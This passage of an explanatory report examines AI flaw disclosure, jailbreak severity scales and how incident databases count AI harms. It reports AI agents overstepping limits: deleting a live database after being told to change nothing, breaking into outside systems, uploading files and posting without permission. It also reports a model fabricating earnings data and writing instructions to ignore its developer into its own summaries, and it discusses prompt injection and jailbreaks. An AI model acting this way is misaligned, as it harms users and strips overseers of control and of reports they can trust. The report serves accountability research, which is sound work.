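Automated scores can add to the confusion. EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, still gave EchoLeak a score of 7.2 per cent in November 2026. That makes little sense, because Microsoft had removed the flaw from the only running copy of the software about 17 months earlier.

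### Where AI flaws don't fit

EchoLeak suited the public disclosure channel fairly well because it let an attacker steal data from a named product, and the product's maker agreed that this was a flaw. Many AI failures are harder to report, such as those that occur only some of the time.

Suppose a tester gets the bank's chatbot to reveal a balance once in 30 tries and reports it to the chatbot's maker. The maker also tries 30 times, sees no leak and closes the report. If the chance of a leak on each try is 1 in 30, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 30 of the maker's tries will show no leak, since (29/30)^30 ≈ 0.36. The maker would need 89 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A retest after a repair can miss a remaining leak for the same reason.

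The model may also have changed in the meantime. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version can be obsolete once the developer improves the system or adds safeguards. If an attack stops working after an unrelated update, neither side can be sure whether the weakness is gone or has only moved, and the next update might bring it back.

#### One flaw, many makers

An attack on one company's model often works on others. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting training data. Its discoverers disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

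Conventional software has this problem when many products share a component, and the CVE rules cover it. Products that share the vulnerable code share one CVE. If several products use another product insecurely when a secure way exists, each gets its own CVE. Language models from rival developers don't share code in this sense, though they were trained on similar data by similar methods. Someone who finds a flaw may have to contact ten developers separately without knowing which are affected, and each extra contact makes a leak more likely.

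#### Repairs that don't last

Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak was incomplete, which also happens with ordinary software. But even a complete fix for EchoLeak leaves the deeper problem of prompt injection unsolved. Gruss blamed the basic design of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted data together, and said a lasting solution would require redesigning them.

Jailbreaks are no easier to eliminate. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. A developer can block a particular jailbreak, but a reworded version may work the next day, which makes "publish after the fix" an awkward rule.

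Conventional security has also had a few weaknesses that can't be fully fixed. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of weaknesses in computer processors. It has no general fix, so manufacturers patch known attacks and add other layers of defence. They suggest treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. They also think some AI flaws will need longer disclosure periods. Anthropic's shorter deadlines are consistent with this because they apply to flaws that its models find in other companies' software, which a small code change can often fix.

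### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The CVE rules forbid rejecting a flaw merely because it involves AI. But they advise against counting a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. Most guardrails and safety filters are imperfect detectors, so a new way past one will often get no CVE. A buyer therefore can't judge a guardrail by its number of CVEs.

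The CVE Program's working group on AI has made a similar distinction. Zafran, a security vendor, reports the group's early view that a prompt injection that only evades detection should generally not get a CVE, while one that exposes personal data could. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group found most problems in applications built on AI models rather than in the models.

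NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is still doing what it was trained to do, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to limit or detect the hostile request. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the website in front of it is to blame. It adds that a CVE for a model would give users nothing to act on, because nearly every model is open to the same kinds of attack. It allows a possible exception for models that someone deliberately corrupted during training.

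NVIDIA's argument works well for EchoLeak, whose CVE names Copilot and not the language model inside it. It is less convincing when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests and presents those refusals as a safeguard. NVIDIA describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the definition in the current CVE rules also covers violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A rule that the model must refuse to help with hacking could be such a policy. NVIDIA's business depends on AI models, so it also has an interest in whether vulnerabilities are blamed on them.

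Transluce takes a middle position, treating a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to help attackers soon and feasible to fix. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, can count as vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how many would meet the condition that a specific fix exists.

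#### The jailbreak that took a model offline

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed scale. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access altogether.

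Anthropic called the reported technique "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same work. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI confirmed this, but the figure covers only that technique.

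The finder of EchoLeak and the maker of the affected product agreed that the flaw was critical and kept it private for five months. In the Fable 5 case, the maker and the government disagreed about whether the problem was serious, and millions of people could have lost a service within days over a flaw that outsiders couldn't assess.

Anthropic responded with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

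- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or learn the technique

The first criterion is sensible, but it favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can do the same work. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust, and suggests moving it to OWASP. The post discloses that its writer helped found OWASP's rival scoring project. Resilient Cyber also notes that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does far more damage in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shopping chatbot.

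### Proposals for a reporting system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed plan for disclosing AI flaws. It proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer.

A standard report would identify the system and version, describe the flaw and the policy it violates, and give the developer what it needs to reproduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues want developers to accept reports on a wide range of harms, including those that a security team would normally reject. Researchers could then report flaws that will never get a CVE, such as a chatbot giving worse loan advice to women.

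#### Legal protection for testers

Testers can often install ordinary software on their own computers. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's computers, so an outside tester needs an account and must accept its terms, which may forbid the attempts that testing requires. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading developers often do not protect good-faith security researchers. A tester who finds something embarrassing could lose access or face a lawsuit.

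US prosecutors have had instructions since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it may not cover testing a chatbot for bias, because it applies to the search for security flaws. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask developers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against testers who follow agreed rules.

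Criminals and researchers send the same prompts, so a developer might object that criminals would claim to be researchers. The agreed rules are meant to address this. They might, for example, require a tester to avoid other people's data, report promptly and keep the method private for a set period. A developer could still act against anyone who broke the rules.

#### A shared channel

With a shared channel, a finder could send one report to a coordinator, which would pass it to every developer likely to be affected, as CERT/CC already does for conventional software. Such a channel might have alerted Google to the training-data attack that OpenAI had patched. It might also have helped after the failures in Irregular's tests.

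Some researchers want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI. They argue that AI flaws are too different from software flaws, and that rules designed for software could impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or the software around it. The cases so far mostly support their view. CodeWall got into McKinsey's chatbot through an ordinary database flaw, and EchoLeak needed both a model that followed instructions in an email and software that let the data out. But when a model encourages a distressed user to self-harm, there is no attacker or break-in, and a software security team may not know how to handle the report.

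### What developers and CVE bodies had adopted by late 2026

Adoption of disclosure rules has been fastest where AI finds flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic has new deadlines, and OpenAI has a five-stage plan for fixing flaws found by AI, based on work with the PHP programming language. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

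The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let leading AI companies assign CVEs to flaws they discover. A human would have to validate each finding, and the company would have to supply reproducible evidence and notify the product's maker before publishing. Companies in the trial could not assign CVEs to flaws in products whose makers already issue their own.

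Progress on flaws in the AI models themselves has been slower. Anthropic said it would open a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers could submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 (Quartz, 2026). This programme is much narrower than those Longpre and colleagues have in mind. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed its own severity ratings for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would help developers decide what to fix first, but it would not protect testers or give developers a way to pass reports to each other.

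Records of AI flaws are also hard to count. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), but EchoLeak's record uses a broader category that covers all injection attacks. A search for CVEs under the prompt-injection entry would therefore miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to sort the records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, flaws in software that AI depends on, and everything else.

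The main practical objection to a broader system is the number of reports. Cybersecurity Dive describes software makers struggling with the number they already receive, some of them completely inaccurate. GitHub alone had issued more than 7,000 CVEs by that point in 2026. At a forum in July, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that AI was adding work at every stage, from checking reports to repairing flaws. If every prompt that occasionally produces a bad answer became a formal report, serious flaws could get lost among trivial ones. A standard report format that included the number of tries and the harm done would at least make trivial reports quicker to reject.

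Developers could also accept the disclosure deadlines they set for others. According to Bureau of AI, Anthropic's 30-day limit covers flaws that Anthropic reports to other makers but not flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in Claude can still set a publication deadline, but without the company's prior agreement, and might lose the account needed for further testing.

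## How public AI incident databases collect and count cases

Unlike the CVE system, public incident databases record harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. The best known is the AI Incident Database. It is a limited check on what security firms publish because, although its editors sell neither tests nor guardrails, they can only record what somebody has made public, and that may be a security firm's own announcement.

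### The aviation model

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that aviation and nuclear power studied their failures systematically, while AI companies repeated each other's mistakes because nobody kept a common record. According to the database, airline deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because airlines continually review their own safety.

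Airlines can calculate a crash rate because they know how many flights took off. People outside the AI companies can't calculate a similar rate for chatbots because they don't know how many conversations took place last year, let alone how many went wrong.

According to the AI Incident Database's history, its first collectors ran Google searches and opened promising links from the top three pages of results. They left out hypothetical cases, academic cases, and cases that had caused no real harm. The database opened to the public in 2020.

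### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a news article about an AI incident, such as a bank's chatbot telling one customer another customer's balance. They fill in a form with the article's address, title, author, dates and full text. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and that 123 named people had sent 84 per cent of them, an average of about 40 each. Some of these contributors run searches or set up alerts, but most send in stories they happen upon, so the database's contents depend partly on what they like to read.

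An editor then decides whether the story qualifies. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Did the event harm someone, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

The leaked balance counts as an incident. If a hired tester had extracted a dummy balance instead, the editor would normally file the report as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a known harmful event. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft said nobody had exploited, would also be an issue under this rule.

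Under the database's rule on near misses, an event counts if someone outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank clerk who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. The event usually doesn't count if the system's built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore collects the failures of commercial guardrails and leaves out most of their successes, so it can't show how well they work.

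Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event. A second newspaper article, a lawsuit by the customer and a fine from the regulator would all go under one incident number. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). It had roughly 1,460 incidents at about that time, an average of about four reports per incident, though a few famous incidents presumably have dozens.

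Finally, the editor writes a title and a short description, and labels the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever was harmed. Editors use words such as "reportedly" because they don't investigate the facts themselves. An entry shows that a source made an allegation specific enough to record, but it doesn't independently corroborate that allegation.

### Cases that are hard to date or separate

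Database editors acknowledge that some cases are hard to date and count this way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors could have treated each family as a separate incident, but they made one record for the whole scandal.

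Repeated failures cause the opposite problem, because a single record can cover many events. One record about Tesla's driver-assistance software covers an official investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while another covers a single pile-up in a tunnel, and each adds one to the total. When a popular chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of people, editors can't write an entry for each case, and most cases would go unnoticed anyway.

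Some harms have no identifiable victim. In one entry, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors included the case because of the possible damage to society.

Editors prefer to date an incident by the day of the event, then by the day harm first occurred. If they have neither, they use the date of a lawsuit or news report. Some dates still look doubtful. For example, the entry for a British man who lost £140,000 to a deepfake scam is dated 1 January 2020, which may be a placeholder.

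People also disagree about how to label incidents. Researchers at CSET developed a detailed scheme for classifying harms and revised its definitions repeatedly, which reduced the disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it. By 2024 they had applied the scheme to 214 of the database's 750 or more incidents. Anyone who uses those labels to describe AI harms in general is relying on less than a third of the incidents collected by then.

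### What the yearly totals measure

The usual headline figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. A vendor could put that on a slide as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such totals mix three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

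Very different changes could have produced the same 55 per cent:

| Hypothetical change from 2024 to 2025 | Use | Harm per use | Share recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems became more harmful | same | × 1.55 | same |
| People used them more | × 1.55 | same | same |
| Journalists or editors caught more cases | same | same | × 1.55 |
| Systems became safer, but use doubled | × 2 | × 0.78 | same |

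Driverless cars may be an example of the last row. McGregor told a NIST workshop that they are getting safer per mile while companies deploy them more widely, so the number of crash reports could grow even as the technology improves.

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, as saying that the rise in recorded cases partly reflects closer media scrutiny. But he also said that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

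#### The 2026 figures

The latest figure for 2026 is 148 new incident numbers in May, June and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The three previous quarters had 101, 108 and 109, based on the number ranges in his roundups for August to October 2025 and November to January. The twelve-month total is 466.

These are dates of entry, but many of the events are older. Of the first 100 incidents in the latest batch, 40 are dated before 2026, including 32 from 2025. If the AI Index counts incidents by event date, as its note about revising past years suggests, those 32 alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 394. Comparing a recent year with an older one is therefore risky, because editors have had less time to add incidents from the recent one.

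An editor's curiosity can also affect the count. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, then worked backwards through the local press to see what else the international media had missed. At least 13 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Those 13 equal a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harms occur. The research was still worthwhile because it preserved cases that few outsiders would have found.

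#### Changes in the rules

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents. They propose recording these reports as "issues" and treating repeated failures of the same system as "variants" of a known incident. Broadening the definition of an incident instead would have sharply increased the total, even if AI systems were causing no more harm than before.

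The current guide took effect on 1 October 2026. It allows one record for a whole campaign and further records for individual events within it, if each is useful on its own. A deepfake campaign with two well-documented victims could therefore produce three incidents. The separate records help a reader looking for one of the victims, but they make the total number of incidents harder to interpret.

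#### Records and harms

Even a perfect count of records would be a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user sought support. They found two matching records for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of the 2025 cases must come from three records that summarise many conversations, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of records rose sixfold, but the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of what OpenAI chose to publish.

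They suggest estimating use and harm separately, and not claiming a trend when the evidence is too weak. This is much better than quoting the raw total of incidents, but it requires figures on use. For most AI products, outsiders have to piece those together from surveys and company statements.

### How the other collections differ

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that finds cases automatically. Language models sort clusters of related articles from a news service into incidents, hazards and everything else. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database. By mid-November its total was about 19,051.

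Some of the difference arises because one event can be counted more than once. The software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later, for example because someone sues, may be counted as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues think this inflates the count. The monitor also includes some trend stories that don't describe a single event.

AIAAC, an independent repository, covers "controversies" as well as incidents. In May 2024, it had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Both depend mainly on general news and trade media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

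| Collection | Where cases come from | What qualifies | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to them | Language models |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, mostly news | Incidents and controversies | Human reviewers |
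| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Whatever that database accepts | A language model labels, people spot-check |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case studies of attacks on AI | Illustrates an attack technique, in a real attack or an exercise | – |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Reports of specific failures and general failure modes | A weakness, whether or not it did harm | – |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories | Failures and demonstrated flaws of AI agents | Two human reviewers |

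The last three databases include entries that the first four would mostly reject. ATLAS organises attack techniques, so a researcher's demonstration can be as useful there as a criminal attack. The AI Vulnerability Database held only about 40 vulnerabilities when *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) described it. Adding up entries from all seven databases would combine crashes, scandals and laboratory tests, and count many events several times.

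The MIT tracker is the easiest to misread because it looks like a separate source but uses the same records as the AI Incident Database, which is why the two agree about which incidents occurred. It adds a consistent set of labels, and its developers report that the labeling model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two experts. Neither test assessed whether the underlying news reports are accurate or complete.

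#### Nobody knows how far they overlap

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many events appear in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the sources probably overlap substantially, but they didn't match the records.

Measuring this overlap could, in principle, help estimate how many incidents both collections miss. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 50 appear in both. The second list then contains half of the first list's incidents. If the two lists were independent, the second would probably include about half of all incidents, so the true total would be about 400.

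AI incident lists aren't independent, however. Both lists will probably include a chatbot scandal that makes the front page and miss a quiet failure at a small insurer. That would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so 400 would be closer to a minimum.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*) gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 of them (19 per cent) as duplicates. That share is the closest thing to an overlap figure, but they warn that they can't tell from the number of duplicates how many events nobody disclosed.

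### The Irregular affair as one record

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show how incident counts depend on what a database treats as one incident. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a single record, with a machine-written summary that attributes the events to a misconfigured test environment. The AI Incident Database has a separate record for Meta's case.

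The OECD's record happens to match Irregular's argument that the cases had one cause, but the software probably grouped the three developers because journalists wrote about them together in early August. Google confirmed its case six weeks later, outside the four-day window, and the record doesn't include it. By the monitor's usual method, stories about Google's case would go into a new record, even if the cause was the same.

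The labels also don't match the machine-written explanation, which refers to harm to security and property. The only harm type listed is "Human or fundamental rights", so someone who filters the monitor for property damage might miss one of the year's best-known AI security failures.

The affair could add from one to eight incidents to a yearly total. The table shows the effect on two example totals. The first is 362 other incidents of every kind. The second is 44 other incidents in the AI Incident Database's security group, which is four times the group's count for May to July.

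| What one counts | The affair | All incidents | Security group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root causes, on Irregular's account | 1 | 363 | 45 |
| Developers | 4 | 366 | 48 |
| Affected organisations, if all four developers counted the same website | up to 5 | up to 367 | up to 49 |
| Affected organisations, adding up the developers' figures | 8 | 370 | 52 |

The affair barely changes the general total, but it raises the security group's total by 2 per cent or 18 per cent, depending on whether the database counts causes or victims. If most security incidents involved shared suppliers like Irregular, a database that counted victims could report several times as many incidents as one that counted causes, and both totals could be correct.

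### Security failures in the databases

Atherton placed 11 of the 148 incidents added between May and July, or 7 per cent, in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. This is the nearest available figure for the share of security incidents, but it is a rough one. The group includes a case with no attacker, in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a user's emails despite her orders to stop. It excludes 27 incidents of AI-assisted scams and fraud, some of which a security firm would count as attacks.

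If "security incident" means that someone attacked or manipulated an AI system, the share is smaller still. At least three of the 148 fit that description:

- Somebody hid a prompt injection in a Brazilian court petition.
- Meta's support chatbot reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts.
- A user reportedly tricked a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok into transferring $200,000 in tokens, using a message in Morse code.

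These cases are evidence that the attacks security firms describe also happen outside tests. Three cases, or even 11, are too few to show a trend, but the low share doesn't mean such attacks are rare. A family that loses money to a deepfake may talk to a local newspaper, while a company whose AI assistant leaked documents has little reason to.

#### How many entries depend on vendors

None of the general databases seems to publish the share of entries that rest on a security vendor's report. The agent registry offers a partial answer, because Kumar and colleagues recorded how each case became public:

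| How the case became public | Records | With real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempt seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that the finder disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 59 per cent of the registry but less than 3 per cent of its cases of real harm. They came from both vendors and independent researchers, so 59 per cent is not the vendors' share. Still, a list of "AI incidents" can easily fill up with things that researchers proved possible. EchoLeak is in the registry, but Kumar and colleagues marked it as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

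A single prolific publisher can shift the results. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 per cent involved real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of those records. Without that site's records the share rises to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent. The share rises because the list contains fewer demonstrations, not because the agents have become more dangerous.

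Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, Enkrypt AI's new owner, and declare that it sells products for securing agents. They have been more careful than most vendors in that they separate cases of harm from demonstrations and refuse to estimate failure rates. But one curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so nobody has measured whether two people labeling the cases independently would agree. For 390 of the 487 records, it is unknown whether a safeguard held or failed, so the registry cannot serve as evidence for or against guardrails.

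A vendor can also be the accused party in an incident. One of the 11 incidents in Atherton's security group concerns a threat report that the vendor Koi Security wrote with AI assistance, which allegedly led to a company's web domains being blocked.

#### Why failures inside companies seldom appear

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and disclose it. The database must then collect the report, and the event must meet its rules for inclusion. If half of the remaining harms made it through each step, 1 in 64 (1.6 per cent) would reach the database.

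When a failure happens inside a company, the hardest steps in getting it recorded are the first ones, noticing it and making it public. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions. A company that does notice a failure may keep quiet because, as McGregor argues, a written record of harm could help someone sue it. Unless the failure is leaked or announced, there is no article for anyone to submit to a database.

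The inclusion rules remove more cases. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that errors confined to testing don't qualify, and the MIT tracker classifies only 2 per cent of incidents as occurring before deployment. The rules make sense for a collection of real-world harm, but they exclude most of what paid testers find, however serious the flaw.

Incident databases include internal failures when someone discloses them. The latest batch includes a report that an AI agent inside Meta gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't supposed to see it.

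### Where incident records are useful

The databases provide the strongest evidence when the claim is only that a certain kind of incident has happened. If a vendor warns that an attacker could talk a support bot into handing over an account, a buyer can look for a case in which that happened, read the sources and see who was harmed.

Public AI incident databases are poor at ranking companies. A large developer has many entries partly because it has many products and users. Editors can also change a company's total by merging two duplicate labels. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. For example, when a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Meta but often can't tell which tool made the video.

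Incident records can also expose gaps in security tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. All of them are prompt injections, and by their mapping the set covers three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. The registry, by contrast, includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

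An agent could resist all 1,054 injections and still do the same. A bank that plans to give an agent access to its records could show its testing firm a few of those 92 cases and ask which ones the proposed test would have caught.

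## Why companies withhold failure records and what reporting schemes require

The companies that build and run AI systems have the best records of how those systems fail. A bank can read its chatbot's conversations and ask its engineers what went wrong, while an incident database depends on news stories. In June 2026 McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, argued that fear of lawsuits is the main reason companies don't share these records.

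Someone who sues over an injury or loss must show that a harm occurred. An incident record describes a harm, and a good one explains its cause. US courts can order a company to hand over such records, in a process called discovery. An honest account of a failure therefore helps anyone who sues as well as the company's engineers, so the better a company understands a failure, the more reason it has not to write it down.

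McGregor thinks the risk is growing because courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the result. Companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the labels "harm" or "incident".

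He has no figures on how many failures go unrecorded. But if he is right, companies will be more willing to publish failures that hurt nobody than failures that could lead to lawsuits, and outsiders can check whether they are.

### What developers published in 2026

Some disclosures in 2026 seem to contradict McGregor. Anthropic searched its own records and reported break-ins that two of the affected organisations had not noticed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself told the government. The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

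OpenAI published six safety incidents on 16 September, along with a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developer's messages into 27 summaries of its own work. In another, a model searched GitHub for other people's leaked access keys, failed to get the information it needed, and made up earnings data. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking and used an internal software store as a message board.

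None of these six cases involves an identified person who was hurt or lost money, as we would expect if McGregor's argument is right. Break-ins by AI models also seem to carry less legal risk than one might expect. Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, and it is hard to say who intended a break-in that a model carried out by itself. But that is only one law, and a hacked company might still sue for negligence.

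OpenAI was less forthcoming when incidents affected outsiders. In early September, researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised the new procedure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

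#### OpenAI's reporting procedure

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment. Safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days reported |

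An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company. Legal and security obligations can delay publication of the details. A case like the break-ins during Irregular's tests, which involved an outside tester and several hacked organisations, would probably go on the slowest track. The procedure therefore has its firmest deadlines for cases where outsiders have the least at stake, though OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates.

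A reporting deadline also has no effect until someone notices the problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the behaviour in its six cases was observed "in the last six months", but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October, about eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that case.

The 2026 disclosures weaken one part of McGregor's argument. AI developers store transcripts automatically, so a record of a failure often exists even if no one wanted one. Fear of lawsuits can still discourage a company from searching the transcripts and writing down what caused the failure. Anthropic did both, but most companies that only use AI have no research team for this work and nothing to gain by publishing the results.

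### What lawyers do to breach reports

Ordinary cybersecurity offers better evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what people write. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people about what happens after a company is hacked. The group included 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, and the interviews mostly covered practice in the United States.

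A hacked company with cyber insurance first calls the insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. Hotline staff recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list, and a lawyer often hires them on the victim's behalf. This can keep their findings out of court, because US law protects some communications that a lawyer needs to give legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), a companion article by three members of the same team, cites a CrowdStrike report that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

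Most of the lawyers discouraged formal written reports. One said they used to get a written report about 75 per cent of the time, but now went without one at least 75 per cent of the time because of a court ruling about a report on a breach at the bank Capital One. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims.

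Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an expert recommends a fix in writing and the client doesn't make it, a plaintiff can call the failure negligence. Most lawyers therefore preferred to relay advice in conversation or on slides. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

#### A penetration test left in draft

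The same caution affects tests that companies commission before any attack. Most of the lawyers took steps to keep such assessments confidential, although several doubted the protection would hold up in court. One said that after a recent penetration test with terrible results, they told the testers not to write a final report and to "keep this in draft form".

If a customer later asked for the final report, that company could truthfully say there wasn't one. Woods and colleagues think lawyers rarely interfere this much with tests, and usually make only superficial changes to the contract and the report. Still, besides requesting the report, a buyer should ask when testing took place and what the testers found.

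#### How far the interviews can be trusted

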